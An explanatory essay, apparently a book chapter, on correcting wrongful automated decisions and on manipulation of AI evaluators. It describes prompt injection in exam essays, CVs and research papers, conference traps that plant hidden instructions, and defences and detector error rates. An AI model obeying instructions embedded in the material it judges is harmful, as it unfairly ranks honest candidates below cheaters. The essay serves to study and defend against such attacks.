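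Reopening decisions can hurt the people it is meant to help. An agency that recalculates 10,000 benefits may find that 2,000 people received too little and 500 too much. If it demands money from the 500, people will dread the next review. It should pay the 2,000 what they are owed and let the 500 keep the extra money unless they deceived the agency. England did something similar in 2020, when it withdrew the A-level grades a formula had produced but didn't lower anyone's result.

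University places are harder to restore because giving one to a wronged applicant may take one from somebody else. Suppose a course has 100 places, and a corrected rerun shows that 12 rejected applicants should have been among the 100. The 12 people who got in instead did nothing wrong and may have turned down other offers. The university could admit the 12 wronged applicants this year if it has room, or guarantee them places next year. If next year's course also has only 100 places, the guarantee would take places from 12 people who haven't applied yet, so the university should add places where it can.

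When a fault affects hiring, the job may already be filled. If a fault removed 200 applicants for one job before a recruiter considered the other 50, at most one of the 200 lost the job because of it, and nobody can know who. If all 250 applicants had equal chances, each had a 1 in 250 chance of getting it. The employer can't owe all 200 a year's salary, but it can tell them what happened, correct its records and consider them properly for the next vacancy. If it used the same software for 100 similar jobs, the same people may have lost a much larger chance of being hired across those jobs, which makes compensation easier to justify.

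Time limits can protect finality without leaving people with no remedy. A limit should run from the day a person could reasonably have discovered the fault, and it should not protect an organisation that knew about it. Australia's tribunal had rejected averaging in case after case, so the government could hardly claim to have relied on settled decisions. A university that finds an unexpected fault three years later has a better argument for letting its admissions stand, though it could still correct the marks.

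## How AI evaluators are manipulated and what protects against it

Software can misjudge thousands of people by accident, as Robodebt did, but people also distort scores on purpose. Hanna could have padded her essay with phrases that the software rewards. A rival could have falsely reported her for cheating, or the university could have raised the cut-off after seeing her mark. Organisations need protection from candidates who cheat, and candidates need protection from rivals, false accusations and organisations that change the rules.

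### How far candidates can move a score

The oldest way to manipulate an automated evaluator is to give it more of whatever it counts. *GradingAttack* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which extra descriptive words made automated graders accept wrong answers, and human markers rarely noticed anything odd. Some language models still give higher marks to complex sentences.

Language models also have a weakness of their own, which security researchers call prompt injection. Because a model receives the essay along with its prompt, it may obey an instruction that the student has written into the essay. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that adding such an instruction to national exam essays raised an unprotected model's scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points,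 and the largest gain was 16.

A student sitting an exam usually doesn't know the questions in advance, the detailed marking criteria or which model will mark the answers. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a student could achieve by adding the same text to every answer. Even simple attacks raised scores in the tests, which used five models as markers and 30 questions in four subjects, with 100 real student answers per question.

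When a candidate manipulates an AI that ranks job applicants, other candidates move down. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When all ten had the same experience and one CV contained a sentence praising the candidate, that candidate rose about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 but less than one with GPT-4o-mini. In another test, where half the applicants had ten years' experience and half had five, an explicit instruction to DeepSeek in a less experienced applicant's CV raised that applicant by 6.5 places on average, enough to move from eighth to first or second. The advantage almost disappeared when about eight of the ten CVs contained such text, but an honest applicant was then competing against about eight who had cheated.

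Models differ just as much when they review research papers. Li, Xiong and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, 2026) had 12 models score 898 papers with and without a hidden instruction. Among papers that first scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised about 76% of scores from Gemini 3 Flash and 9.5% from GPT-5.4. Newer models were not always safer. OpenAI's figure had fallen from 68% for the much older GPT-4o-mini, but Google's had barely changed since Gemini 2.5 Flash. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that scores rose by an average of only about 0.35 points across 1,441 papers. Because results vary this much and current models are newer than any of these, a university needs results for the exact system it uses.

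Most real manipulation is less sophisticated than these attacks. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found text hidden from human readers in about 1% of them. In more than 90% of those cases, the hidden text was ordinary professional content, such as a list of skills, and included no instruction to a model. Applicants were already hiding text in 2019, when the target was keyword-matching software. In the part of the data that goes back to 2019, the share of CVs with hidden text rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

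### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. There were probably more, because authors could have removed the instructions before making their papers public. One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because all 18 papers asked for favourable treatment, which a trap doesn't require.

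The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) treats hiding instructions for an AI reviewer in a paper as misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with AI. An author could argue that the instructions should therefore have had no effect, but ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares hiding them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among papers they had already accepted for 2025. They reported the authors to the conference's board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and people had probably booked their travel.

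The next year, ICML used hidden text to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. The organisers put a request in each paper to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. Normally, only an AI would act on this request. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing on behalf of papers submitted to the conference, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers.

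The evidence against the reviewers was unusually strong. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every flag. The penalty is harder to defend where co-authors who had broken no rule also lost their paper.

### False ratings and changed rules

An honest person can still get a false score if other people supply the data. Uber deactivated drivers over low customer ratings. Suppose a platform removes anyone whose average falls below 4.6 out of 5, and a driver has 100 ratings that average 4.7. Three false one-star ratings would lower her average to 4.59, and she would lose her work on the platform. The platform could ignore the lowest 5% of every driver's ratings, which would exclude all three. But it would also ignore some honest complaints, so staff should read any report of dangerous driving. The driver also needs to see which ratings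 lowered her average and when she received them, or she can't show that they came from people with a grudge.

Conference organisers can also add hidden text to papers. In 2026 another large AI conference, NeurIPS, put hidden requests in papers to catch reviewers who used AI. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, found one and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors were cheating, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He changed his mind when he found hidden text in a second paper. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers. But a reviewer who noticed it and didn't report it could have marked the authors down for text they had never seen.

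The organisation that makes the decision has the most power to manipulate it. If Hanna's appeal raised her mark to 65, the university could say that the cut-off had been 66 all along. A tamper-evident log would expose this if the university had recorded the cut-off in it before seeing any marks.

However, some changes made after the results are known are legitimate. Exam boards often set grade boundaries after marking because one year's paper is harder than another's. A university should therefore fix the method in advance, for example by announcing that it will admit the 100 students with the highest marks, and let the cut-off follow from that. If it has to change the method, it should log who made the change, when and why, and apply the new method to everyone.

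Locking the marking scheme before the official run may not be enough, because an employer could try many versions beforehand. Suppose it wants a particular applicant out of ten to come first and writes 20 versions of the instructions to the model. If each version independently had a 10% chance of putting him first, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. The employer could then lock that version and truthfully say it had never changed it. Real versions would produce similar rankings, so the chance would be lower. To prevent this, the employer should choose its instructions using past applications, and the model provider's system should log every trial run, since the employer could leave trials out of its own log.

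### Openness and gaming

People can't challenge a rule without knowing it, but knowing it helps them game it. Suppose passing a course is worth 10 hours of work to each student, and padding an essay takes 2 hours for each extra mark. Padding is then worthwhile for anyone who needs fewer than five extra marks. If the cut-off is 65, everyone who would score between 60 and 65 without padding pads and passes.

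The university could respond by raising the cut-off to 70. The students who passed would then be those with honest marks above 65, as the university originally intended. But a student on 66 would have to spend 8 on padding that taught her nothing, and would fail if she refused.

This adjustment also works only if padding takes everyone the same effort. A student with a private tutor might need one unit of effort for each extra mark and pass even though their honest mark is 61. Another student, whose honest mark is 67, might need four units for each extra mark, find that adding more than two isn't worth the effort, and fail.

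Disclosing scoring criteria leads to real improvement when improving is the easiest way to get a higher score. If honest study takes 1.5 units of effort per mark and padding takes 2, students within about six marks of the cut-off will study. If study takes 3 units, they will pad. A university can disclose that it rewards a clear discussion of the control group, because the easiest way to appear to understand the control group is usually to understand it. If it discloses that its software rewards long sentences, students will write longer sentences without necessarily learning more.

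Verifying the facts behind a decision also helps prevent manipulation. A lender that tells applicants it counts their debts encourages them to pay those debts off, and it can check with other lenders whether they have. When a score is easy to game, it is often because it measures something that shouldn't count. That is also a good reason to challenge the score, so keeping its rules secret mainly protects a bad measure.

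Fraud detection is a harder case. If a benefits agency publishes the amount that triggers an investigation, some people will claim just below it. The agency can keep the amount confidential but still show an accused person her own data and explain what looked suspicious. If she disputes the method, a court can examine it privately.

A check can work without being secret. ICML's check on reviewers was easy to get around and publicly known for almost the whole review period, but it still caught hundreds of people. As Agarwal and colleagues say, it may have caught only careless reviewers who pasted in an AI's review without reading it closely. NeurIPS kept the details of its check secret to keep it effective, which led Auer to wrongly suspect honest authors.

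### Protecting the score

The simplest defence against prompt injection is to mark where the candidate's text begins and ends and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested four kinds of warning, some of which described the attacks in advance. They also tested guard models, which screen answers before marking or check the marker's reasoning afterwards. Simple attacks still succeeded. A warning is only more text in the model's input, so it can't guarantee that the model will ignore the candidate's instructions.

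Giving the model only what a person would see is safer. Software can turn a document into an image, read the words in the image and compare them with the text stored in the file, a check that Lin recommends for journals. An employer could then delete any text that appears only in the file, whether it is an instruction or a list of skills. This does not catch visible padding, and it can introduce errors because software that reads images may misread words, as it did with Hanna's "causal".

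Adding more scorers can make manipulation easier if a university simply combines their scores. Suppose a hidden instruction fools two models 76% of the time and a third 9.5% of the time, and that these chances are independent. If the university uses the middle of the three scores, the instruction works whenever it fools at least two models, which is 61% of the time, so the university would do better to use the third model alone.

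Disagreement between the models is more useful. In the same example, the instruction fools some but not all of the models 89% of the time. If this produces a large gap between their scores, the university can send the essay to a person. The instruction fools all three only about 5% of the time. Real models often make the same mistakes, so all three would probably be fooled more often than that, especially if they came from the same company.

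The university can also have people re-mark a random sample of essays without seeing the software's marks. This can catch visible padding as well as hidden instructions, because a person who reads only the visible essay will often give it a much lower mark than the software did. But small samples can miss rare cheating. If 10 of 1,000 students cheat and the university re-marks 10% of the essays, it has about a 35% chance of picking none of theirs.

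A small sample also deters people only if the penalty is severe. Suppose a student will fail unless she cheats, passing is worth 10 to her, and cheating has no downside unless she is caught. If the university re-marks 10% of essays and always recognises cheating, she still passes nine times out of ten, so the penalty must be more than 90 to deter her. If it re-marks 25%, a penalty just over 30 is enough.

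Baxi and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny near the cut-off, where a small change can alter the result. This works well against padding, which takes a lot of effort and usually adds only a few marks. But a hidden instruction can get a weak essay one of the highest marks, so the university should also check a sample of the top-scoring essays.

Before using a system, an organisation should test its defences on realistic submissions. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 real CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. Two found only 5 and 7 of the 100, because they were built to find instructions and most of the hidden text was lists of skills and similar content. The third found 87, but more than 99% of the CVs it flagged had no hidden text. An employer that had tested these detectors only on obvious instructions might have thought the first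 two worked well.

The tests should also include several candidates cheating at once, as Baxi and colleagues suggest, because an attack that works for one person may not work for eight. The organisation should repeat the tests whenever the provider updates the model. Passing a test shows only that the system resists the attacks it included, so random re-marking is still necessary after release.

### Innocent people among those flagged

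Zhang and colleagues also built two detectors for hidden text in CVs, and people checked a sample of the results. When both detectors flagged a CV, they were right in all 100 cases checked. A flag from only one detector was right 60% of the time for one and 48% for the other. The false alarms included decorative text and fragments left by software that converts documents. Acting only when both detectors agreed would have protected the wrongly flagged applicants but, on the study's figures, would have missed about 29% of the real cases.

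How sure an employer needs to be that a CV contains manipulative text depends on what it does next. If it deletes the suspicious text and scores the rest of the CV, one detector is enough, because a mistake may remove only a decorative heading. Before rejecting an applicant, it should have a person check the file and ask her for an explanation, because she could lose a job by mistake and may never learn why.

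Universities face a harder version of this problem when they suspect that AI wrote an essay, because they can't delete the suspicious part and mark the rest. Many use detectors that estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Suppose 5% of 1,000 students cheat, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 45 of the 50 who cheated and 19 of the 950 who didn't, so about 30% of the flagged students are innocent. That share depends heavily on how many students cheat.

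| Students who cheat, out of 1,000 | Flagged and guilty | Flagged and innocent | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 200 | 180 | 16 | 8% |

A university doesn't know which row applies to it, because it can't count the students who cheat without getting caught. A company's advertised 2% false alarm rate therefore doesn't mean that a flagged student is 98% likely to be guilty.

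The false alarm rate can also be much higher for some students. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites a test in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays written by people with English as a second language. Goldbach used to build plagiarism-detection tools and favours assessing students in other ways. The test dates from 2023, so newer detectors may do much better. But even if a detector wrongly flags only 10% of honest second-language writers, and the other rates in the example stay the same, about 68% of those it flags are innocent.

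A second detector can help, but both may react to the same feature of a student's writing. If one detector mistakes plain, regular sentences for AI writing, another trained on similar texts may well do the same. Two detectors may also contradict each other, as they did in a New York case.

### What an accuser has to prove

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, got zero for a history essay in 2024 after the detector Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. He denied using AI to write it, and his parents ran it through two other detectors, which both gave a 0% chance of AI authorship. The university found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His professor then emailed him that he had expected the university to make its own decision, but that it seemed to treat students as responsible by default.

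In January 2026 Justice Marber annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) and told the university to remove it from Newby's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation. The university had also ignored the other detectors' results and denied Newby an adviser, and the same officer had issued the decision and handled the appeal. Adelphi is private, so Newby had no constitutional claim, but New York courts can check whether a private university acted rationally and followed its own rules. Marber did not decide whether Newby had used AI or whether detectors are reliable. Adelphi might have won if it had shared its evidence, considered Newby's and given the appeal to someone else.

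In England and Wales, students can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA's *Casework note* says that the burden of proving misconduct must be on the university. The university should give the student all the relevant evidence, including any detector report, and weigh that report against other information. It should also consider whether the detector is biased against the student's writing style because of a disability or because English isn't their first language. It should give clear reasons for its finding and its penalty.

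Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the OIA published six summaries of AI complaints in July 2025. In one of them, OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, an autistic student had supplied notes and plans for an essay. The panel compared the essay with the student's earlier work but didn't share all of that evidence, so the student couldn't comment on it properly. The panel also failed to consider everything the student had sent. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

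Talking to the student is often better than relying on a detector, but universities can also handle these conversations badly. One relied entirely on an oral exam in which an international student showed a poor understanding of his coursework. He said he had forgotten much of it because of the delay, and the OIA found that nobody had asked him how he wrote it or shown him the evidence beforehand. Another university said a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA found from the transcript that she had admitted only to looking up synonyms on Google.

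Invented references look like much stronger evidence, because language models are known for making them up. A postgraduate whose essay contained invented references said he had mixed up his many sources, and he supplied the real ones along with earlier drafts. The university offered to reconsider after the OIA pointed out that it had not explained why it rejected this evidence. In another case, the OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had told the examiners that AI helped write the dissertation but had not declared it on the required form.

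The OIA applies the balance of probability, so misconduct must be more likely than not. In the example with 5% cheating, a flagged student is about 70% likely to be guilty, so a university might argue that the flag alone is enough. But the 70% depends on guesses about how many students cheat and how the detector treats writers like her. The university can also get much better evidence by asking for her drafts. Suppose 80% of honest students can produce convincing drafts, compared with 10% of those who cheated. A flagged student with convincing drafts is then about 77% likely to be innocent, and one without them is about 91% likely to be guilty. A student without drafts may still be honest and not have kept any, so the university should hear her explanation before it decides.

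Some universities already refuse to rely on a detector alone. RNZ (2025) reported that Australian Catholic University said it had dismissed about a quarter of its misconduct referrals after investigation, including every case where Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. This protects students from a wrongful finding, but they still have to go through an investigation.

The Dutch Council of State set a higher standard in three judgments in the summer of 2026, ruling that universities must prove AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", according to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court*. One student from Groningen had submitted a thesis with false entries in its bibliography. He said ChatGPT had garbled the list when he asked it to reorganise the entries, and he produced an earlier version without the errors. The university replied that three sources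 cited in the text were missing from the bibliography and must also have been invented. The judge searched for them online, found a suitable source for each and cleared him.

The other two students lost. One, in Rotterdam, had let AI compile whole bibliographies and had not properly declared it. The other, in Maastricht, denied using AI and blamed her errors on incomplete notes, but the judge couldn't find those errors in the notes she submitted. The court accepted that it had no conclusive evidence but decided fraud was the best explanation. This seems a weaker test than "beyond reasonable doubt" suggests, since the best available explanation can still leave much doubt. But the judge did test her account against her notes.

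Universities can't solve the problem by ignoring suspected cheating. Research for England's higher education regulator, cited by Goldbach, found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard, sometimes in minutes. Drafts will also become weaker evidence as AI gets better at faking them. Goldbach would assess how students develop and defend their work as well as the finished essay. A ten-minute conversation with each of 1,000 students would take about 167 hours. Talking only to the 64 students the detector flagged would take about 11 hours, but then only they, including the 19 who were innocent, would have to defend their work.
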